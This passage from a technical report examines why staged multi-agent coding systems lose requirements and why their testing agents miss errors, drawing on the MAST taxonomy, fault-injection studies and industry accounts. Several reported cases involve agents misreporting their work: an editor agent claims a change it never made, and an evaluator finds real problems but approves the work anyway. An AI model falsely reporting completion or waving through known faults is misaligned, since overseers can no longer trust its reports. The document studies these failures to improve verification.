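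In the ablation, which used GPT-3.5, removing any part of the repair made it less effective, though removing the code check did the least harm. With MetaGPT, expanding the plan worked much better on its own than rewording the request, which makes sense because MetaGPT's plans are abstract. PairCoder, whose plans are clearer, gained more from rewording. A builder can save some of the expense by first reading a few plans to see which problem the system has.

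The full repair adds about a quarter to the running time. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the average attempt went from 10.9 to 13.6 seconds for self-collaboration, from 14.8 to 18.4 for MetaGPT and from 16.4 to 20.1 for PairCoder. Most of the added time comes from the monitor's two extra model calls. The coder also reads a longer plan, which uses more tokens.

A separate monitor may not be necessary. Lyu and colleagues considered putting its instructions into the planner's prompt, but preferred a separate agent because it can be added to an existing system without changing the other roles. That makes it more convenient, but doesn't show that it improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a planning prompt that already covers edge cases, data structures and the output format in one call. In *The Specification Gap*, an agent that merged two incompatible halves of a class passed 89% of tests once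 it had the full original description, the same as a single agent. Adding a report of the conflicts between the halves didn't help further. It therefore makes sense to try a fuller planning prompt, and to give the coder the original description, before adding another role.

The monitor also leaves a wrong plan in place, at least by design. Doan, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *CollabCoder*, describe a system that can change either the plan or the code. It runs the program on test cases and, if any fail, carries out three analyses. One looks for errors in the plan, another looks for errors in the code on the assumption that the plan is right, and a third checks whether the two match. The system then chooses what to revise:

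decision = the option d with the highest sum of wᵢ × confidenceᵢ(d) × agreementᵢ(d)

Here d is either "change the plan" or "change the code", and the sum runs over the three analyses. Confidence is how strongly an analysis supports that option, and agreement is how well the analysis fits with the other two. The weights w are 0.4 for the plan analysis and 0.3 for each of the others. For HumanEval-26, this process would start if the code returned [1, 2, 3, 4] where a test expects [1, 3, 4], and the system could then correct the code or replace the word "duplicates" in the plan.

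With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CollabCoder averaged 82.5% across HumanEval, MBPP and their ET versions, compared with 80.2% for CodeSIM, the best earlier system in the comparison. CollabCoder also used fewer model calls per problem, 4.1 instead of 4.9. The gain in accuracy is small, and it may not come entirely from choosing whether to revise the plan or the code, because the two systems differ in other ways too.

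People who approve plans face the same gap. In interviews for *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how developers plan with coding agents, participants distinguished agreeing with a plan from trusting the agent to carry it out. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code because they had already seen the plan. Skipping the code review is risky when a sound plan can lead to a wrong program. A reviewer could easily approve "remove all duplicates", but running the program on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] would immediately expose the mistake.

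## Why the testing stage misses errors

Running a program exposes a mistake only if the tester has the correct result to compare with the output. In a staged system, the tester is usually the same model as the coder and often works from the coder's program. It may check only that the code runs, misread the task in the same way as the coder, test for the wrong result or stop before the job is done. In most experiments that removed one stage at a time, testing still contributed most to correctness, but it catches crashes far more reliably than misunderstandings.

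### Code that runs but breaks the rules of chess

ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its review phases but was unusable, because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that many testing agents checked only such things as whether the code compiled or whether "TODO" comments remained, even though their prompts told them to verify the work thoroughly. A program that let rooks jump over other pieces would pass both checks.

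Tests written for the game can be almost as weak. The paper prints five tests from a chess program that MetaGPT generated. Each puts a piece on the board, makes a move such as knight from b1 to c3, and checks that the program accepts it. None checks that the program rejects an illegal move, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five.

The printed code also has a fault that the five tests can't catch, because none of them moves a pawn. In the tests, White's pieces start on row 0, so its pawns start on row 1. But the code allows a white pawn its two-square first move only from row 6, so White could never open with that move. A pawn that later reached row 6 could crash the program, because the code would look two rows ahead on a board that ends at row 7.

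Functional tests can also miss security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written repairs that pass syntax and functional checks but leave a vulnerability in place or add one.

### Tests that repeat the coder's mistake

*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) analyses a collection of runs. In one run from that collection, a program had to schedule a daily job with cron, a tool that starts other programs at set times. Cron's hour field takes a whole number from 0 to 23, but the coder put both hours and minutes in it. The tester checked the scheduling but didn't question the format.

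In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests written by language models catch faults in generated code. They collected wrong programs from five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and had the models write tests for them. A test counted as catching the fault only if it failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. When the models wrote tests from the task description alone, they caught about 25% of the faults. When they wrote the tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation, they caught about 14%.

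Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to catch. The difference between them matters more, and it appeared with all five models.

Giving the tester the original task as well as the code raised the share of faults caught by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could be chance. When the prompt includes the code, the model seems to base its tests on what the code does rather than on what the task requires. Repeating the user's request in every prompt may therefore help a tester less than a coder.

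Writing more tests did not solve the problem either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to question and revise its own tests, it wrote 78% more tests than when it worked from the task alone, but caught fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was usually above 95% whichever method the models used. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage of faulty code is a weak predictor of whether the tests will catch the fault.

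Catching more faults doesn't necessarily produce more correct programs, because the coder still has to fix the faults. With GPT-3.5, FlowGen scored about the same whether the tests came before or after the code.

### Wrong expected values

A tester can understand the task and still get the answer wrong. In one trace that Cemri and colleagues print, the agent has to find the missing score in a set of nine quiz scores with a mean of 70. It counts ten scores instead of nine and answers 130. The correct answer is 60.

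If a tester made the same mistake while testing a function that finds a missing score, its test would fail a correct function and pass one that incorrectly returned 130. In a system that sends failures back for repair, the engineer might then change working code until it gave the wrong answer.

Generated tests commonly contain wrong expected values. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found them in the output of all three tools it examined, including GPT-4o. Konstantinou and colleagues observed that tests written from the task alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than other tests but caught more faults, probably largely because more of their expected values were right. The researchers did not measure this directly.

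### Stopping early, or excusing the fault

HyperAgent, a multi-agent system that repairs existing software, had to add a parameter to a function in Flask, a library for building websites. Its editor agent wrongly reported that it had made the change. Another agent ran a test, which failed because the function didn't recognise the new parameter, but a reviewer who read only the editor's report would have had no reason to doubt it. Cemri and colleagues classify the editor's mistake as premature termination.

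A tester may find a fault and still approve the work. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a team of planner, generator and evaluator agents. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its judgements seemed reasonable.

### What the MAST study counted

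Cemri and colleagues organised such failures into MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts first read 150 traces (full records of runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each) from five systems and described what went wrong, without a preset list of categories. This led to 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, coordination between agents and verification. The final dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems.

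These are the modes most relevant to staged coding.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| System design | Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Coordination | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Coordination | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
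| Coordination | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Coordination | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Verification | No verification, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |

Across all 14 failure modes, system design accounts for 44.2% of failures, coordination for about 32.4% and verification for 23.5%. Many later papers quote figures from an earlier version of the study, which used far fewer traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the same three categories.

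The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of recorded failures, not the chance that a run will contain one. The mix also depends on which systems the researchers ran. Of the traces, 760 (46%) came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, and another 597 came from agents solving maths problems or answering general-knowledge questions.

Withheld and ignored information make up less than 3% of the failures. This may still be consistent with the evidence that staged teams lose requirements at handoffs, because annotators often label the visible symptom when the cause may lie in an earlier document. For example, if a product manager shortens the request and the program then lacks a feature, an annotator may record a disobeyed requirement.

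The study's categories deserve more trust than its exact percentages. Three people labelled 15 traces, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions between rounds, and reached the often-quoted agreement of 0.88 (Cohen's kappa). Trained annotators can therefore apply the categories consistently. However, OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the 1,642 traces, and its agreement with people was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were ones people had not marked.

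### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same tasks

On 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's standard operating procedures help its agents follow their role instructions, while ChatDev benefits from separate review and testing phases.

They also ran both systems with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B. The table shows their failure counts, summed by group. Each column covers 100 runs, and one run can contain several failures.

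| Group | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Coordination | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| Verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |

MetaGPT's weakness in verification is much greater with Qwen than with GPT-4o. It disappears with CodeLlama, perhaps because that model was too weak to make use of ChatDev's extra phases.

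ChatDev's design failures are less serious than one might expect from their number. With Qwen, 190 of the 230 were repeated steps or failures to notice that the work was finished, which waste tokens but may not make the program worse. E2EDev likewise found that ChatDev's conversations often continue after the agents have agreed.

Cemri and colleagues may have run a smaller MetaGPT team without a product manager or an architect. The log printed with the chess tests comes from a role called "SimpleCoder", and they describe MetaGPT as having agents "such as a Coder and a Verifier". If so, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of the missing roles.

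A run can succeed despite a verification failure. People checked whether the programs from 30 runs of each system did what the task required. The percentages in the paper imply that 10 of ChatDev's programs and 12 of MetaGPT's succeeded. Incorrect verification occurred in 4 of these 22 successful runs and in 10 of the 38 failed ones. A careless check does no harm when the code is already right, which may be why a careless tester can go unnoticed for a long time.

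### The Wordle word list

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program it produced chose words from a fixed list. The researchers then specified that the game should have no fixed word bank and should pick a new word at random every day. ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors.

A tester who plays the game once will see nothing wrong, because the list contains real words and the guessing works. To find the fault, the tester has to compare the code with the request.

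The researchers blame how ChatDev interprets specifications, since making the request more explicit didn't help. That is plausible, but the second request is also harder than it looks, because a program without a word list has to get its words elsewhere, such as from an online dictionary, and there is no source given in the part of the request quoted in the paper. The researchers don't report giving the same request to GPT-4o alone, so we can't tell from this case whether ChatDev's team of agents or the model was at fault.

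### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tested whether better design would help by changing ChatDev in two ways, keeping GPT-4o as the model. They first rewrote the role prompts. In some earlier runs, the chief product officer had ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints, so the researchers allowed only the senior role to end a conversation. They also instructed the test engineer to look for edge cases specific to the task and not to settle for superficial ones.

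The second change let the process return to earlier work, whereas ChatDev normally goes through its phases once. The process ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or when it reached a limit on repetitions. The main text describes this as checking the program against the high-level goal of the task.

| Version of ChatDev | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
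| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Repeated review | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points on the small programs are the study's best-known results, but they amount to three and five more programs. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the larger difference is about 12 points, so chance could explain it. The first gain also can't be attributed to clearer authority alone, because the tester's instructions changed at the same time. Repeated review gives the team more attempts as well as a better check.

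Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, which included a two-player chess game and a body-mass calculator. Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvements substantial.

They tried similar changes on a pair of agents solving 200 maths problems, this time with six repetitions. Adding a verification section to the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Replacing the pair with three specialists, including a verifier, raised it to 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, both changes brought the score to about 89%. Asking for verification in the prompt therefore worked at least as well as adding a verifier.

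### Errors planted in one role

Real traces rarely show how far a single mistake spreads, because a failed run usually contains several. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, therefore planted errors. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote one agent's prompt so that it would make subtle mistakes or intercepted its messages and replaced some lines with faulty ones. The experiments began in 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

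The researchers compared three structures on programming, maths, translation and the evaluation of texts. In a linear team, such as MetaGPT or self-collaboration, each role passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, one agent oversees others that also talk among themselves. Planted errors lowered the average score by 23.7 points in linear teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. (The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams and doesn't explain the difference.)

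Hierarchical systems may tolerate faulty agents better for reasons other than hierarchy itself. In one of the two hierarchical systems, a judge decides after two agents debate a problem, so the judge still has one agent's answer when the other is faulty. The tester in a linear coding team sees only one program, so a second, independent solution might protect that team just as well.

Of the four tasks, programming had the largest average drop, at 22.6 points. In the self-collaboration team, which apparently used GPT-3.5, a faulty coder reduced the HumanEval score from 76.2% to between 41% and 43%. The tester was working normally but missed many of the errors.

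Errors by earlier roles lowered scores more, since later roles build on them. MetaGPT scored 26.8% on HumanEval with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

Huang and colleagues also found that logic errors did more harm than syntax errors. Three systems, including MetaGPT, scored higher when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the errors became easier to notice. Comments could also mislead the agents. In one example, all six systems accepted a wrong program after the researchers added a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected.

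Two remedies worked well against planted errors, which a capable coder would not normally make. One told every role to challenge the work it received, and the other added an inspector that checked and corrected each message. With both in place, self-collaboration scored 75.0% despite a coder made faulty by its prompt, recovering 96.4% of the loss caused by that coder. Without planted errors, the remedies raised the score only from 76.2% to 76.8%, which is one more problem solved, so they did very little about the mistakes the model made on its own.

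### Would a better model check better?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures, mainly because changing ChatDev's design improved its results with the same model. This shows that design matters, but a better model might have produced the same improvement.

Their counts for the two open models are more informative. In MetaGPT, moving from CodeLlama to the stronger Qwen cut design failures by 83% and coordination failures by 77%, but verification failures by only 5%. The same change cut verification failures in ChatDev by 82%. The better model seems to have improved checking mainly in ChatDev, which has dedicated phases for it.

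Anthropic's account of its three-agent team allows a comparison of newer models. The planner expands a short request into a specification, the generator builds the program, and the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator also agreed on what to test before the generator wrote any code. For one part of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

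With Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent given the same request as the team produced a game-making program that looked right, but its games did not respond to the controls. The team's version worked, but cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the team also had a planner, so the difference can't all be attributed to the evaluator.

Opus 4.6, a better model, made the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that the generator could already do reliably, but the evaluator still found serious gaps on harder tasks. In a music production program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

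Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied over 2,500 runs with later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Some agents repeated a calculation, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the process required it, for example when an automatic comparison rejected a result. The agents worked for different people or companies and had private files, whereas a tester in a coding team has the code and is told to check it. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models choose to check than about how well they check when told to.

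Teams can also fail to correct an error that every agent can see. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents, some of them about code. The agents ran mostly on small and mid-sized open models. On tasks other than coding, the paper compared failed discussions with successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but failures to correct an error appeared in 94% of the failed discussions and 37% of the successful ones. Teams made up of a single model had more trouble correcting themselves than mixed teams, perhaps because their members missed the same errors. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed.

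Two other papers applied MAST's categories to newer agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that verification failures remained common in failed attempts to repair real software. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), where agents investigated computer incidents, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The overall failure rates that paper reports for its own runs match MAST's to the decimal, which suggests that MAST's figures were reprinted by mistake, so the paper's other numbers warrant some caution.

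The conjecture has held up so far. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still approve faulty work and seldom check one another unless the process requires it. None of these 2026 studies ran a more direct test, which would be to run an unchanged ChatDev or MetaGPT on an old model and a new one and compare the verification failures.

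## Deciding when to use stages and how to check a run

For most programming tasks, a builder should start with a single coding agent that can run its code against tests. A written requirements or design step is worth adding when the request leaves an important question open. A separate role is worth adding when it brings new information, checks the work independently or does part of it in parallel with another agent. Each addition uses more tokens and makes it easier to lose details, so it should fix a fault the builder has seen in the simpler system.

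### Starting with one agent

The builder can find those faults by giving the single agent ten or twenty typical tasks, running each more than once and reading the failures. The table pairs common faults with the smallest change likely to help.

| Fault in the single agent's work | What to try |
| --- | --- |
| It guesses something the user should have decided | A short requirements document, with questions for the user |
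| Its files or methods don't fit together | A design that lists files, names and interfaces, by the same agent |
| It approves its own faulty code | Tests written from the original request, then a reviewer with a fresh context |
| It loses track while searching a large project | A helper agent that reads files and reports back |
| It takes too long on work with many independent pieces | Several agents, each with its own piece |

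Suppose a sports club asks for a program that lets staff delete members. Deleting a member could mean erasing the payment history too, or only hiding the name. The request doesn't specify which, so a requirements step settles the question only if somebody at the club answers it. If the product manager agent picks one instead, a person can at least notice the choice in the requirements document before any code is written. A request that already covers every case gains little from this step, as with the class skeletons in ClassEval.

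A role adds new information if it can see or do something the other roles can't, such as open the program in a browser. A job title alone doesn't add any. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises a post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to the summary, Cognition avoids prompts such as "you're a senior software engineer" and focuses on giving each agent the right material to work from.

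### An invented example with three handoffs

A simple calculation shows how small losses add up. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each of three handoffs: from the request to the PRD, from the PRD to the design, and from the design to the code. If the losses are independent, 85.7% of requirements reach the code correctly:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

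Now suppose that tests catch half of the errors and the engineer repairs 80% of those. The tests then recover 40% of the losses:

0.857 + (1 − 0.857) × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.914

A single agent goes from the request to the code in one pass. This is harder than any one of the team's steps, so suppose it gets only 88% of requirements right. With the same tests, it does better than the team:

0.88 + (1 − 0.88) × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.928

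For a program with ten requirements, the chance of meeting all ten is about 41% for the team and 47% for the single agent.

The lead is small, and modest changes reverse it.

| Change to the example | Staged team | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Each handoff keeps 96% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| The team has two handoffs, not three | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| The single pass gets 85% right | 91.4% | 91.0% |
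| The team's tests catch 65% of errors | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| The single agent has no tests | 91.4% | 88.0% |

The team outperforms the single agent when each handoff keeps more than about 95.8%, when the single pass gets less than 85.7% right, or when the team's tests catch more than about 62% of errors. Merging two documents into one may therefore help more than slightly improving each. The last row resembles several published comparisons in which the team could run and repair its code but the single model could not.

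A team's tests might well be better if its tester works from the task alone. Konstantinou and colleagues measured catch rates of 25% for such tests and 14% for tests written after the code. At those rates, the team would reach 88.6% and the single agent 89.3%, so better tests alone wouldn't put the team ahead here.

Real errors are correlated. An ambiguous phrase that confuses one role will probably confuse the next, so the same requirements tend to fail repeatedly and the total loss is smaller than the multiplication gives. For the same reason, a tester running on the same model may miss those requirements. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a role will read the user's request and restore a lost detail. A builder can replace the invented figures with real ones by numbering the requirements in a few projects and counting how many each document still contains.

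### Staged documents without a staged team

MetaGPT combines staged documents with multiple agents, but either can be used without the other. One agent can write the requirements document, the design and then the code without separate product manager and architect agents, and it still has the whole conversation available. Several agents can also work on one program without staged documents.

Specification-first tools provide the documents without a team of agents. GitHub's *Spec Kit* adds commands to an existing coding agent, and each phase produces a text file that the next phase uses. It works with 30 agents and tools, including Claude, Codex and Kiro, which is itself built around requirements, design and tasks.

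In the workflow described in GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user first enters `/specify` with a short description of what to build and why, and the agent writes a full specification. The user then enters `/plan` with the general technical direction, such as the architecture, and the agent writes an implementation plan. With `/tasks`, the agent breaks both documents into a list of jobs, which it then carries out. A separate file, called the constitution, holds principles for the whole project, and an optional `clarify` command deals with unclear points.

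The sequence is close to MetaGPT's, but the user starts each phase and can correct the specification before the agent plans from it. This keeps the customer involved between stages, as Royce wanted.

The specification still comes from a language model, so the user should compare it with the original request before continuing. A plan can also lower accuracy, as it did when Wang and colleagues had the DeepSeek models plan their own solutions to short contest problems. A specification is more useful for a new application with many open decisions, while fixing a known bug probably requires only a failing test.

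### Cognition's case against splitting the context

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he explains its argument with the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another the bird. If each has only the information the main agent passed to it, the background may look like a Mario game and the bird like something from a different game.

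Yan first proposes giving every agent the full record of earlier work, including the files other agents read and the answers they received. But agents working in parallel still can't see each other's current decisions, so they may choose conflicting libraries or styles even if they all follow their instructions. Yan therefore prefers agents that work one after another, each with the full record of what came before.

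MetaGPT's roles also work in sequence, so the objection to parallel work doesn't apply to them. But the objection to lost context still applies, because each role sees selected documents instead of the full record.

Sharing everything becomes impossible once a long task outgrows the model's context, so Cognition trained a separate model to choose what to keep. Yan also describes planning as a way to manage context, because an agent that commits to a plan early doesn't have to keep summarising its intentions for others.

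By April 2026, Cognition had narrowed its position. Yan now considers some multi-agent systems useful, as long as "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes and the others advise it.

ZenML describes a reviewer agent that receives only the code changes, not the coder's conversation or the specification. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of changes submitted for approval). About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security flaws. According to Cognition, models reason less well over long contexts, so a reviewer that starts fresh notices more than a coder that has worked for hours.

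These figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed, or whether a reviewer with the coder's context would have found fewer. A reviewer without the specification can question an insecure pattern that the user asked for, but it can't notice that a requested feature, such as a login form, is missing. A builder therefore needs both this kind of review and a check of the code against the request, and different agents can do them.

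Cognition had less success pairing its own cheap model, SWE-1.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model it could query for help. SWE-1.5 was not good enough at identifying when to query the stronger model or what to query it about. Pairing two strong models worked better, because each was better at different jobs. Giving the routine roles in a staged team to a cheap model carries a similar risk if those roles must detect gaps in a document.

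### Anthropic's case for parallel teams

Anthropic published its account of a multi-agent research system in the same month as Yan's original post. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* agrees with Yan that most coding tasks contain fewer truly parallel pieces than research does. It also reports that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent.

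In January 2026, Anthropic published a guide to choosing between single-agent and multi-agent systems. Daily Dose of DS lists three situations in which several agents are worth using: keeping irrelevant material out of the main agent's context, searching independent sources at the same time, and specialisation, for example when the job needs conflicting instructions. AI Tech Publishing's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems* reports that multi-agent versions used three to ten times as many tokens as comparable single agents.

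The strongest example of parallel coding is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build the Linux 6.9 kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The team had no product manager, architect or coordinating agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, then merged its changes with the others' and released the claim. Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, improving speed or writing documentation. They worked alongside the agents doing the main work instead of passing documents from one role to the next.

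The agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could take a different one. Progress stalled when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Running 16 agents was then no better than running one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

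Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He warns that the tests must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Still, new features frequently broke old ones near the end, and the compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off. He didn't run a single agent with the same budget, so the project shows that a parallel team can build such a program, but not that a team is the cheapest way to build it.

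A compiler is also an unusually favourable case, since good test suites and a working alternative already exist. Mathematical proof suits a team even better, because an agent can build on another's theorem by reading only its statement, and a program checks every proof. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that Claude used the group's Prove2Me platform to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which required 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says the work used about six billion output tokens.

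Most software has no such exact statement of what each piece must do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the result a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

Cognition and Anthropic disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both recommend a single agent for tightly connected work, and Cognition has its own parallel system. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a large job, such as replacing an icon library throughout a website, among agents on separate virtual machines. Each tests its own changes before reporting back. These agents all write code, so the single-threaded rule presumably applies to each piece, not the whole job. The two companies still disagree about how independent the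 pieces must be. Carlini accepted frequent conflicts between agents' changes and relied on Claude to resolve them.

### Coding agents in late 2026

Current coding agents mostly use helpers, or subagents, to read rather than to play the roles of a software company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in subagent called Explore that can only search and read files. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that long sessions fill up with files and abandoned ideas. A subagent works in its own context and returns only its result.

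This saves space in the main agent's context, but the main agent then depends on a summary. A helper looking for the function that handles logins, for example, should return the file path and the exact lines so the main agent can read them before changing anything.

In October 2026, Anthropic advised some builders to fold their subagents back into the main agent. It argued that using fewer subagents, and showing the agent instructions and tools only as it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost. Notes on jc-aiwiki from a Claude workshop describe a stock-management agent whose score on the builder's tests rose from 62% to 92% when only one subagent remained. The agent also got new tools and reorganised instructions, so removing subagents may account for only part of the gain.

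Less than three weeks later, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the proof divides into thousands of separate pieces, while a stock-management agent's work mostly does not divide this way.

The right number of agents also changes with the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* points out that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. A builder should therefore repeat the single-agent test after changing models and remove any role whose absence makes no difference. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied more on automated review for less central parts of the product.

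### Contracts between roles

If a system needs separate roles, each handoff should have a contract. An input contract lists what a role must receive before it starts, and an output contract lists what it must deliver. MetaGPT's document formats are a partial version, since they specify the headings but don't ensure that the entries are correct.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that agents need this more than ordinary programs do because agents communicate in natural language. In most software, a function that takes a number can reject a word. An agent's role can specify its input only roughly, so the meaning can drift without an obvious error at any step.

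For the calculator that lost its rule about consecutive operators, the contract for the engineer might look like this.

| Part of the contract | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Input: an exact copy of the user's request | A script compares it with the saved file |
| Input: an answer to every open question in the design | A script finds blanks, and the user fills them |
| Output: every planned file, under its planned name | A script compares the folder with the list |
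| Output: every required function name, unchanged | A script searches the code |
| Output: 7, +, * and 3 displays `7*3` | A test runs the program |

Most of these checks need no language model. A search for the required names would have caught the functions that FlowGen and MetaGPT renamed.

*Meta-Agent* has a model write such contracts for each new team. In one example, the agent that writes a function must keep the exact name and inputs, copy the task description word for word and handle every planned edge case. When an output fails its check, the system looks for the source of the error before deciding what to repeat. For example, the code might use "less than or equal to" when the function should test whether two numbers differ by less than a threshold.

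| Source of the error | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| The analyst noted the strict limit, but the coder ignored it | Runs the coder again with feedback |
| The analyst never noted the strict limit | Runs the analyst again, then the coder |
| No agent in the team could fix the fault | Redesigns that part of the team |

This is cheaper than restarting the whole process, as FlowGen does, and unlike MetaGPT's repair loop it can correct an earlier document.

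There is still little evidence for contracts. Removing verification from *Meta-Agent* lowered its score by 7.1 points, while removing planning lowered it by 3.5. But the test was on reading comprehension, not code, and used GPT-4o-mini with a single run of each version. The experiment also removed checks on the agents' construction before they started work, and never removed the contracts alone. The result therefore supports checking in general more than contracts at each handoff.

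A contract should also let a role refuse its input. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, an experiment that planted faults in several teams, including MetaGPT. In one condition, the researchers told an agent to accept another's instructions without question. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. An engineer whose contract is only "implement the design" may likewise implement a bad design.

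### Checking a finished run

A person can check a run with the following list, whether one agent or a team produced the program.

1. Save the user's request unchanged and number its requirements and exceptions.
2. Trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test.
3. Compare the finished files with the design, and the design with the request. Look for missing files, references to files that don't exist and features nobody asked for.
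4. Write tests from the original request before reading the code. Work out the expected results separately, by hand for small cases, and include something the program should reject, such as an illegal chess move.
5. Confirm that the tests actually ran. Then break the code on purpose, for example by removing the rule for consecutive operators, and confirm that a test fails.
6. Use the program as its user would, from the first screen to the last.
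7. Log tokens, money and time for each role, along with the number of repairs by people. Include failed runs.

The trace in step 2 can be a short table. This one is for an invented version of the calculator.

| Requirement | Code | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a. An operator button adds its operator | `handleOperatorClick` | 7 and + shows `7+` | Pass |
| 2b. A second operator replaces the first | None found | 7, +, * and 3 shows `7*3` | Fail |
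| 3. "Clear" empties the display | `clearDisplay` | None | Unknown |

An empty cell is as useful as a failed test. Requirement 3 may work perfectly, but nobody knows yet.

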